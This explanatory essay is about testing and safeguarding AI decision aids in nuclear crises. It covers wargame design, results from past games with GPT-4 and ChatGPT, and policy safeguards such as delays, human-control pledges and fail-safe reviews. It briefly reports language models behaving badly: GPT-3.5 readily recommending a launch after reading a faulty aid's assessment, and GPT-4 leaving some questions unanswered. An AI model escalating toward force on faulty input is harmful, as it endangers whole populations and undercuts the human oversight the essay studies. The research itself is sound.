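Suppose researchers want to test State A's aid using the crisis over the strait. They recruit teams of five, pair teams with similar experience, and toss a coin to decide which team in each pair gets the aid. Both teams receive the same briefing and the same time to decide. The team without the aid should get the same satellite images and intercepts in ordinary staff reports. Otherwise the test would measure the value of extra information as well as the effect of the AI. As in some of the experiments on trust, a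 third group could get the same estimate from a human analyst.

The adversary in a wargame can follow a script, as in CSIS's 2023 games, where the rival escalated every round regardless of what the players did. The players did not know this. A script makes games easy to compare, but a scripted State B can't become alarmed by how fast State A disperses its missiles. To study that reaction, researchers need people on both sides and four versions of the game: neither side has an AI aid, only State A has one, only State B has one, or both do.

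State B should be frightened in half the games and about to attack in the other half, and State A's players should not know which. If State B were always harmless, any aid that recommended doing nothing would score well.

The researchers should also decide before the first game what counts as escalation. The main outcome might be whether State A attacks State B's territory or threatens to use nuclear weapons within three moves. They could also record how long each team took, how the crisis ended, and each player's estimate of the chance of attack before and after seeing the aid's own estimate. If they chose the outcome afterwards from 20 unrelated measures, they could expect about one to show a "significant" difference by chance. The people scoring the decisions should not know which teams had the aid.

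In the debrief, researchers should question players separately before the group settles on a shared story. They can ask players where they thought the 70 per cent figure came from and whether they wanted to challenge it. People are bad at explaining their own decisions, so a player who denies that the aid had any influence may be wrong. Comparing teams gives better evidence of whether the aid had an effect, and the debrief helps explain how.

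### What researchers have run

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) describes a game about a future conflict in East Asia in which every side had autonomous systems. Its lead author, Yuna Wong, says in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the question was whether decisions at machine speed could make a conflict escalate at machine speed. The AI systems that the players commanded and faced were imaginary.

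The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese organisation, gives a move-by-move account of the game. China's AI sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which bewildered the American side. China later sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship and shot down unmanned aircraft hunting its submarines. The United States and Japan responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. China then fired missiles at their fleets.

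RAND reports that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in this game. The account of the moves supports two other causes at least as well. The American side didn't understand the purpose of the Chinese AI's actions, and attacking uncrewed machines seemed less serious than it turned out to be. RAND's published findings don't compare the game with the same conflict without AI, so the game shows one way escalation could happen but doesn't show that AI made it more likely.

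The 29 players in the CSIS games faced a rival with AI but had no AI aid themselves. Knowing the extent of the rival's AI made no significant difference to how much pressure they applied in the first round, and CSIS presents this as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory. That conclusion is too strong, because no group faced a rival without AI and a real difference could easily go unnoticed with so few players. CSIS calls for more games, including some with no AI.

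Jacquelyn Schneider has run games about AI and escalation at Stanford's Hoover Institution for several years. The journalist Joshua Keating played in one in late 2025 and describes it in *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (2026). Keating's team advised China's president during a confrontation with the United States over Taiwan. The team had to decide whether to switch on an AI hub that could coordinate the defences of every Chinese ship in the region. The hub had been 95 per cent accurate in tests. The team switched it on but required a human order before it fired. A few days later in the game, the hub malfunctioned and killed US soldiers.

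The malfunction was apparently part of the script, so it isn't evidence of how often such a system would fail. More interestingly, every group kept the requirement for a human order, however dangerous the crisis became. But the players used their imaginary AI mainly to control weapons, and their caution about letting it fire doesn't show that they would be equally cautious about believing an AI's estimate.

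*Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes a December 2023 game for which George Mason University adapted Hoover's scenario. In the scenario, an American destroyer breaks down in the Taiwan Strait and Chinese forces block attempts to help it. A council of human players and a council simulated by GPT-4 managed the crisis separately, and human players acting as China responded to each. The human council had no AI aid during the game because the researchers were comparing people with AI.

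The humans were more aggressive than GPT-4. They threatened force, launched cyberattacks and escorted ships through the strait, while GPT-4 concentrated on defence and diplomacy. Yet China backed down against the humans and, against GPT-4, attacked two groups of Taiwanese-held islands in preparation for an invasion. A researcher who scored only the American moves would have called the human council more escalatory, although its crisis ended better. Researchers therefore have to record how the crisis ends as well as what each side does.

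This single game is weak evidence that firmness works, partly because the players acting as China were Americans who were not fully separated from the human council's discussions. The debrief was more useful for designing AI aids. It showed that GPT-4 had suggested plans for evacuation, humanitarian aid and public communication that the human council never considered, and council members said they would often have adopted such ideas from an AI or from staff. GPT-4 also did not answer some questions.

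In a second George Mason game, held in November 2025, 15 NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives played against ChatGPT, which played Russia (Wolfe 2026, *Playing the Adversary*). The crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard, and five turns covered about 24 hours. Some players felt constant pressure because the AI replied so quickly, which gives some support to the concern that a fast adversary leaves leaders less time to think.

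The AI stayed below the threshold of open conflict and never made a nuclear threat. Its instructions penalised escalation, so this isn't good evidence that AI is cautious. Experts on Russia also found it more logical and measured than the Kremlin. One noticed that the game of chicken, a familiar part of Russian behaviour, was largely missing.

The Institute for Security and Technology held a scenario exercise on 10 April 2025 with more than 60 officials, technical experts and others. Groups discussed AI in warning, targeting and decision support in four imaginary worlds, which differed in how much AI states used and how well they controlled it. The exercise did not test how participants behaved with an AI aid. Rautenbach sees it as a useful way to explore the subject, though not as experimental wargaming.

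### How many games would be enough

Suppose 30 per cent of games escalate without the aid and 50 per cent with it. Researchers usually accept a 5 per cent chance of reporting a difference when there is none (the significance level), and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one (the power). The number of games needed in each condition is

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.4 × 0.6) + 0.84 × √(0.3 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5)]² / (0.5 − 0.3)² ≈ 93

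The 1.96 comes from the significance level, the 0.84 comes from the power, and the 0.4 is the average of the two escalation rates. Smaller effects take far more games to detect.

| Escalation with the aid, if 30% without | Games needed in each condition |
| --- | --- |
| 40% | 356 |
| 50% | 93 |
| 60% | 42 |
| 70% | 24 |

Running 93 games in each of two conditions, with one team of five per game, would require 930 people. At two games a week, the 186 games would take almost two years, by which time the AI's developer would probably have replaced the model. With only ten games in each condition, researchers would have about a one-in-eight chance of detecting the rise from 30 to 50 per cent.

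| Study | Games played | How people and AI were involved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RAND | 1 | People commanded and faced imaginary AI |
| CSIS | 2 | People faced a rival with imaginary AI |
| Lamparth and colleagues | 48 human teams | People controlled an imaginary AI weapon, and researchers compared them with LLMs |
| Jaffer and Jones | 1 | Researchers compared people with GPT-4 |
| Wolfe | 1 | People faced ChatGPT |

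Counting players instead of games can make a study look larger than it is, because players who discuss a crisis together influence one another's answers. If the 29 CSIS players sat in four rooms of about seven, and answers within a room had a correlation of 0.2, they would provide about as much information as 13 people deciding alone.

Researchers can run a wargame with human players many times. Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* reports that a nuclear crisis game Schneider devised in 2018 had been played 115 times, by people including former heads of state and senior NATO officers. The game did not test an LLM adviser, but if half of the 115 games had included one, researchers could have reliably detected a rise in the escalation rate from 30 to about 56 per cent.

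An LLM could make long series of games cheaper by playing the adversary, as ChatGPT did in the Arctic game. It would be available every day and, unlike a script, could react to the players. But if it was always as measured as Wolfe's Russia, the games might not show escalation that depends on an angry or frightened opponent.

### Did computerised wargames go nuclear more often?

Stanford HAI's 2024 policy brief *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* states that a 2021 study found nuclear use more likely in wargames with heavy computer automation. The research paper behind the brief, by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, makes the same claim and cites the wargaming historian John Emery. If true, this would be important evidence that automation itself makes escalation more likely.

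Emery's study, *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), compares two games that people played by hand at RAND in the 1950s. In the first, designed by RAND's mathematicians, players used pegs and chips to manage the economies, alliances and armies of 19 countries under fixed rules. A hydrogen bomb attack destroyed 30 to 60 per cent of a country's capital and killed 15 to 40 per cent of its population. The game escalated to nuclear war several times. In one round, the American and Soviet players opened with hydrogen bombs, and a third player, representing the Middle East, then occupied both countries.

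RAND's social scientists thought this absurd and designed their own game. Specialists played the governments of countries they knew, could propose any plausible move, and argued with referees about the consequences. Other players added events outside any government's control, such as famines and deaths of important people. The game was played four times in 1955 and 1956, and the players never used nuclear weapons.

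Neither game had computer players. The mathematicians hoped computers would later handle more of such games, and one described a human player as "something like an analogue computer". Emery explicitly contrasts these hand-played games with the computer-based ones that followed. Emery's study therefore can't show that computer players were more willing to use nuclear weapons, although Lamparth and colleagues also cite it as evidence of this.

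Emery argues that the realistic game made players feel responsible for their decisions, while the abstract one let them treat deaths as numbers. That is plausible, but the two games also had different players and rules, and Emery acknowledges that it is not certain why the mathematicians' players used nuclear weapons so readily. Later role-playing games at MIT give Emery's explanation some further support. The political scientist Reid Pauly examined 26 of them, played between 1958 and 1972, and found nuclear use in only two.

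RAND later automated the players. In *New Methods for Strategic Analysis*, Levin and Builder (1982) describe a system in which machines made the decisions as well as calculating the results. They present it as a way to make the reasons for each move explicit and repeatable. To show that automation increases nuclear use, researchers would need to play the same scenario many times with human players and many times with machines.

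The 1950s wargames raise the question of whether an AI aid that presents deaths as percentages makes leaders more willing to cause them. Researchers could test this by giving two groups of players the same aid and advice, but showing one group only the percentages and the other a description of what would happen to the cities.

### What a game leaves out

Players know that nobody will die, so they may take risks they would refuse in office. Many still take the game seriously. Emery reports that in a survey of 77 participants in MIT's games, 65 per cent described their emotional involvement as "extreme" or "intense".

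Games also encourage action. People who have given up a day for a crisis game rarely want to spend it waiting, and in the CSIS games the rival attacked even if the players were conciliatory. This matters less when researchers compare teams with and without an AI aid, because the pressure to act affects both groups. But if 95 per cent of teams escalated without the aid, researchers could detect almost no increase among teams that used it. Organisers should test the scenario first and adjust it until some teams without the aid escalate and others do not.

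Leaders in office rarely play in wargames, though there have been exceptions, such as the Pentagon's 1964 Sigma games on Vietnam. The Hoover Institution's *To War or Not to War* (2024) lists McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, and Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, among the players. Pauly found that elite players were more reluctant than others to use nuclear weapons, so a game with students could overstate the danger. Warning officers and analysts are easier to recruit than leaders, and they are also the most likely to use an AI aid every day.

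An aid that the organisers simulate may be better or worse than a real one. If they write its messages, it will probably never ignore a question, as GPT-4 did, or invent a source. But a real aid might offer a useful option that the organisers hadn't thought of. Using the real system avoids these differences, but an LLM may give each team different advice. Researchers could let the advice vary and play more games, which would test the aid as leaders would use it. Or they could record one set of answers and show it to every team, but the result would then apply only to those answers.

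### Results for and against the claim

The clearest evidence that AI aids speed escalation would be that teams with an aid attacked a frightened adversary more often or sooner than teams without one, but responded no better to a real attack. The table uses invented figures to illustrate how three kinds of aid might affect the teams.

| Effect of the aid | Teams that attack a frightened State B, without → with the aid | Teams that act in time against a real attack, without → with the aid |
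| --- | --- | --- |
| It accelerates escalation | 30% → 50% | 60% → 60% |
| It makes teams more forceful in general | 30% → 50% | 60% → 80% |
| It helps teams tell fear from aggression | 30% → 15% | 60% → 80% |

The second row also supports the claim, though a government that expected to be attacked might accept the extra risk. The third row would be strong evidence against the claim for that aid and scenario.

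The claim that AI decision support speeds escalation would also be in doubt if escalation rose only when the aid gave wrong advice and real aids seldom made that kind of error. Researchers should therefore report results for good and bad advice separately.

Finding no significant difference between teams with and without an aid does not rule out that the aid makes escalation more likely. If 30 per cent of teams escalated in both conditions after 93 games in each, the data would still be compatible with the aid raising the rate by up to 13 percentage points. Ruling out a rise of more than about 5 points would require roughly 645 games in each condition.

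## Choosing safeguards

A full series of wargames could take years, but governments are buying AI aids now, so they have to choose safeguards on weaker evidence. At best, they know roughly how often an aid is wrong and what people do when it is.

### Does the aid help on balance?

Consider only crises in which the adversary is not about to attack, so that any strike is a mistake. An aid that correctly reports low risk should make a strike less likely, while a false alarm makes one more likely. In the Petrov-like experiment, which Tao, in *AI-nuclear integration*, summarises, 8.8 per cent of people struck without an aid. After a wrong alarm from an AI that had always been right before, 31.4 per cent did. Suppose that 5 per cent strike when the aid correctly reports low risk. If the aid is wrong in a share w of these crises, it lowers the total number of strikes when

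w × 31.4 + (1 − w) × 5 < 8.8

This is true only if w is below about 14 per cent. Among people who had already seen the AI fail, 9.1 per cent struck after the wrong alarm. Using 9.1 per cent instead of 31.4 per cent raises the limit on w to about 93 per cent.

The 5 per cent is an invented figure, and the result depends heavily on it.

| Strike rate when the aid correctly reports low risk (invented) | Highest tolerable error rate, no failure seen in training | Highest tolerable error rate, failure seen in training |
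| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 23% | 96% |
| 5% | 14% | 93% |
| 8% | 3% | 73% |

These numbers are not predictions of what would happen in a real crisis. The 31.4 per cent figure comes from only 35 people, and the uncertainty in that figure alone means the 14 per cent limit could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. The calculation also leaves out crises in which an attack is coming, where a good decision aid might save a country.

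A limit of 93 per cent seems too high, since nobody would buy an aid that was wrong nine times in ten. It assumes that people who have learned to doubt the aid's alarms still believe its reassurance. If they ignore the aid instead, their strike rate when it is right goes back to 8.8 per cent, and the aid prevents nothing. Training of this kind can make a bad aid less harmful but not useful.

The 14 per cent limit is also stricter than it sounds, because it applies to a whole crisis rather than to each check. If a warning system gives a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of its checks, and its errors are independent, it has a 14 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in about 155 checks. A system that checks once a minute would exceed the limit in under three hours.

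### Safeguards inside a government

The easiest safeguard to add is to show leaders the raw data beside the AI's assessment, so they can notice when the two don't match. The Irregular Warfare Center argues that Petrov could dismiss his console's warning because he understood how the satellite system worked and knew it could fail. An official who receives a 94 per cent probability from a model whose reasoning nobody can reconstruct has much less basis for rejecting it.

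However, the experimental evidence on showing staff the raw data is discouraging. Tao's participants could read all the warning indicators, and nearly a third of those with the reliable AI still struck. They were short of time, and the main drawback of this safeguard is the time it takes to read the data. It might work better if staff read the data and wrote down their own estimate before seeing the AI's, but the experiment did not test that order.

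Training that includes failures has the best evidence of any safeguard here, although that evidence comes from the same small study. The training is meant to break the trust that builds up when a system has never been wrong, but it may also lead staff to distrust good warnings. Tao's trainees saw the aid fail in one practice crisis out of four, whereas a real aid might fail once in several hundred uses, so people trained this way may expect far too many errors. Exercises should therefore also include surprising warnings that turn out to be correct. Tao points out that months or years of good experience could rebuild the trust, so staff would need to repeat the training.

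*The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) argues that armed forces could manage AI risks better than companies do, because the military controls its users through testing, doctrine and rigorous training.

A government can also require sources that share no sensors or model, so that one fault can't produce several matching reports. Tao recommends running AI aids in parallel, never feeding one aid's output to another, and training them on different data. GPT-3.5's readiness to launch after reading a faulty aid's assessment is good evidence against chaining aids together. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 also support using separate sensors. A second system costs money, and somebody has to decide what to do when the two disagree, possibly within minutes. The US military has been doing the opposite with Maven, which replaces several older systems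 with one.

Before a leader sees any recommendation to use force, staff could be required to present the best case that the adversary is acting out of fear. This addresses the habit of reading every precaution as preparation for an attack. It would take a few minutes, and it could falsely reassure a government that faces a real aggressor. There is little evidence for it. Elbaum and Panter more than halved escalation in a simulated crisis by asking an LLM to think about de-escalating, but leaders may react differently from an LLM. The European Leadership Network (2026) held a workshop on human and machine bias that used a prototype simulation of a nuclear crisis, with uncertain information and AI-assisted inputs. A similar simulation could compare teams that must hear the case that the adversary is afraid with teams that don't have to.

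The last internal safeguard is a minimum delay before any irreversible step, such as an attack on another state's territory. It is meant for decisions that leaders would change after seeing the next report. In Ellsberg's model, suppose a state loses 60 by striking first and 100 by being struck first. If an hour's delay reveals that no attack was coming, the state avoids the loss of 60. If the adversary attacks during that hour, the state loses an extra 40. The delay is worthwhile if discovering a false alarm is more than two-thirds as likely as being attacked during the hour. Better targeting weakens the case for waiting because it reduces the loss from striking first. If that loss is only 30, discovering a false alarm has to be more than 2.3 times as likely as being attacked.

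None of the main experiments on AI advice tested a fixed delay. During the Cuban missile crisis, advisers changed their minds over several days, but one case can't show how often an hour would be long enough for that. A missile already in flight may arrive in half an hour, so a one-hour delay would also rule out launching before impact.

An hour's wait would not have stopped State A from dispersing its missiles, because a government can call dispersed missiles back. But a wait before the attack on State B's launchers might have given analysts time to notice that the aid's estimate had climbed to 90 per cent partly because State A had lost two radar stations, and that State B had struck nothing else.

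### Pledges of human control

A government can adopt all of those measures alone, but it can't make its adversary do the same. The best-known safeguard between states is a promise that people will keep control over nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states as having made this promise in some form: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. The other two are Israel and North Korea. The count depends on what qualifies as a promise, and by a stricter standard Russia has made no public commitment.

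The US–China statement of November 2024 was important because two rivals made it together. But it concerns the decision to use nuclear weapons, and State A's president kept control of that decision throughout the night, so the pledge would not have affected the 70 per cent estimate or the radars.

After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides had reached a broader understanding that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would cover conventional attacks, the point at which the crisis over the strait became a war. But "involved" is a weak requirement, because an officer who approves an AI's plan after a glance would meet it. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans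 in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

Kimball argues that keeping a human in the loop is necessary, but that the principle lacks agreed definitions and accountability mechanisms. He wants the nuclear-armed states to report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations and to accept independent audits. He also proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. In State A, a firebreak could have stopped the threat score from changing the radars' mode until an officer approved the change.

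### Action at the United Nations

In 2025, the United Nations General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control. Such resolutions put pressure on nuclear-armed states but do not bind them.

On 4 December 2026, the 75 countries committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (Lederer, 2026) reports that all nine of those states boycotted the conference, which was the first to review the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Melissa Parke, who leads the campaign behind the treaty, said the conference had influenced the nuclear powers anyway, citing a new British inquiry into the veterans of nuclear tests and a wider French compensation law. Even if the conference did prompt those steps, compensating victims is much easier for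 a government than opening its command systems to outsiders.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a more promising place for such talks because five nuclear-armed states belong to it. According to Goodman's *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026), the treaty's 2026 review conference deadlocked over Iran and ended in May without agreement. The conference also failed to address the connection between AI and nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026). In late November, Khotcholava still found divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and the peaceful uses of nuclear energy (*The fault lines that persist six months on*, 2026). The treaty is therefore unlikely to produce a rule on AI decision aids soon.

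### Hotlines and notices of accidents

A hotline helps when signals are misread, because one leader can tell another what a military movement means. Washington and Moscow set up theirs in 1963, after exchanging letters had proved slow during the Cuban missile crisis. The Institute for Security and Technology wants to build a broader system called CATALINK, described alongside *IST at STRATCOM* (Cortino, 2026) as a resilient global communications system for preventing conflicts from starting or escalating. A global system could help in a crisis involving several states, where separate lines between pairs of capitals might carry different accounts.

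Technology is rarely the only obstacle to crisis communication. India had a working military hotline with Pakistan in March 2022 but did not use it to explain its stray missile. Leaders may also suspect that a call is meant to buy time for an attack. But a secure line costs little, and it becomes more valuable as fake audio and video make public statements harder to trust.

Agreements to report accidents address states' reluctance to call each other by requiring them to do so. A 1971 agreement requires the United States and the Soviet Union, now Russia, to notify each other immediately of unexplained incidents that could involve a nuclear detonation. India and Pakistan have agreed to announce ballistic missile tests, but that agreement would not cover a test of the BrahMos, which is a cruise missile. Such agreements apply to particular events and weapons. A new one could cover any unplanned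 military movement caused by software, whether or not it involved a weapon.

China and the United States took a step in this direction in September 2026, when they agreed to create a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). China's account of the talks also mentioned continuing a dialogue on AI and jointly preventing its misuse (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026). The announcement did not make clear whether a false threat score in a military system would count as an AI-related incident. If it doesn't, the work on military communications could matter more in a crisis than the AI channel. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

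### Fail-safe reviews

The Nuclear Threat Initiative describes fail-safe reviews as comprehensive, independent and periodic checks that nuclear and related systems are safe from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. It wants every nuclear-armed state to carry out a new generation of reviews that take account of AI. A state can review its own systems without trusting other states or revealing the results.

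These reviews look for faults that go unnoticed because they arise between two systems. In State A, a reviewer who listed everything connected to the threat score would have found the radars. Reviewing AI is harder than reviewing older equipment because, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative points out, the people who build the most advanced models generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI. A review team would need both kinds of expert, with security clearances and enough independence to report bad news. It would also have to repeat the review whenever a supplier changed the model.

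The evidence that such reviews work is mostly historical. NORAD began checking its outgoing warnings only after the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, and an earlier review could plausibly have suggested the same check. But nobody knows how many accidents past reviews prevented, and reviewers can't test for failures that nobody has imagined.

### Does a human in the loop help?

Most of these measures depend on a person stopping a bad decision. Critics argue that keeping a human in the loop achieves little if that person sees only what the AI presents. Kahn writes that having a human in the loop creates a false sense of security. The Nuclear Threat Initiative asks what meaningful control would look like if decision-makers rely on AI-generated assessments, or have so little time that they need AI to keep up.

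The Petrov-like experiment supports part of this criticism and extends it, because some participants followed the AI's wrong advice even with all the evidence in front of them. But 24 of the 35 who had always seen the AI succeed refused to strike, as did 40 of the 44 who had seen it fail. Human approval was an imperfect safeguard in this experiment, but it blocked most of the mistaken strikes, whereas a system that carried out the AI's recommendation automatically would have struck every time.

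But those people could see the 25 indicators. The criticism is much stronger for a president who hears only a percentage and a ranked list and has little else to go on except a general feeling that attacks are unlikely. With the Chinese ship, officials were able to stop the operation because someone found out what the cargo really was.

Kahn also gives an example in which human control is less safe. When an F/A-18 fighter takes off from an aircraft carrier by catapult, a computer sets the angle, and manual corrections make a crash more likely. In its flight manual, the Navy tells pilots to "remain out of the loop" but watch closely. This example is a poor guide to decisions about war, however. Engineers can learn from thousands of catapult launches whether the computer is better than a pilot, but no comparable record exists for judging an adversary's intentions.

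Governments that promise human control could measure it in exercises. They could insert unannounced false assessments, give officials only the information they would have in a real crisis, and count how many errors the officials catch. They should also insert true warnings, because an official who rejected every assessment would catch every false one. If officials caught 30 per cent of the errors when they saw only the AI's summary and 80 per cent when they could question an analyst, the government would know that access to an analyst was a stronger safeguard than requiring an official's signature.

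### The military objection

Military officers can fairly object that delay and disclosure may lose a war. If State A waits an hour, it might lose track of launchers that destroy its ports the next morning. If it tells State B which events make its radars switch to tracking, State B could stay just below the threshold or trigger the switch on purpose. Caution in buying AI also carries risks. Kahn argues that adoption should be "neither too slow nor too careless", and that the fighting in Ukraine and the Middle East has shown the dangers of failing to adopt these tools. Kahn's argument weighs against Tao's recommendation of a temporary moratorium on LLMs and other opaque models in nuclear decision support.

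Applying the delay only to starting an attack would partly solve this, because forces could still disperse, shoot down incoming missiles and return fire. A state whose nuclear submarines can survive a first strike also loses little by waiting. A moratorium that covers only nuclear decision support would still let conventional forces use AI.

The case for delaying a response to a warning is weaker for a state with a small army next to a large one, because losing the first hour of a conventional war might mean losing the war. Such a state may reasonably choose a delay of minutes, or none, and spend more on independent sensors. The shorter delay makes its warning system's errors more dangerous, since there is less time to catch them.

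Disclosure is easier to defend when it leaves out technical details. State A could tell State B that no radar changes mode without an officer's approval, without revealing a threshold that State B could exploit. State A could also benefit from its training, independent sensors and review results while keeping them secret. The main difficulty with disclosure is convincing State B that it is true.

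### Why promises about software are hard to verify

Inspectors under nuclear treaties usually have something physical to measure. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. A 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors could tell the missiles apart by measuring the neutrons coming from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz write that AI has no similar method for detecting harmful behaviour before it happens.

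Suppose State A invites State B's inspectors to examine its decision aid and confirm that it can't move radars. The inspectors could check the code and record a digital fingerprint, a short number that changes if anyone alters the file. A matching fingerprint a year later would show that the file hadn't changed, but not that State A was running that file or had no second copy connected to the radars. Engineers could install a different version within minutes of the inspectors leaving, much faster than a state could hide or rebuild a missile force.

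Inspection has limits even when State A gives honest access. The inspectors could read every number inside a neural network and still be unable to say how it would assess a crisis that was new to it. Fujimoto and Benz note that methods for explaining what happens inside these networks are not yet mature enough to give evidence that experts would generally accept. Giving access would also show State A's rival how to fool the system. Finally, inspecting software cannot show whether the officer who approves an order thinks about it first.

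Fujimoto and Benz therefore point to confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation rather than agreed limits. Two states could watch each other's exercises, exchange lists of the military functions in which they use AI, or practise reporting an accident. Either state could mislead the other in all of these activities, but repeated contact would give the other side chances to notice inconsistencies.

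States can also limit the damage software can do by making promises about hardware. If State A stores its warheads several hours away from its missiles, no false alarm can lead to a launch within minutes, whichever AI model the state uses. Inspectors can count warheads in a storage site, and satellites may detect the trucks that move them. Kimball similarly wants states to abandon plans for prompt nuclear retaliation. Military planners will object that stored warheads are an easier target, and that both sides might race to load them in a crisis. Separate storage is therefore safest for states that could still retaliate with other forces if the storage sites were destroyed.
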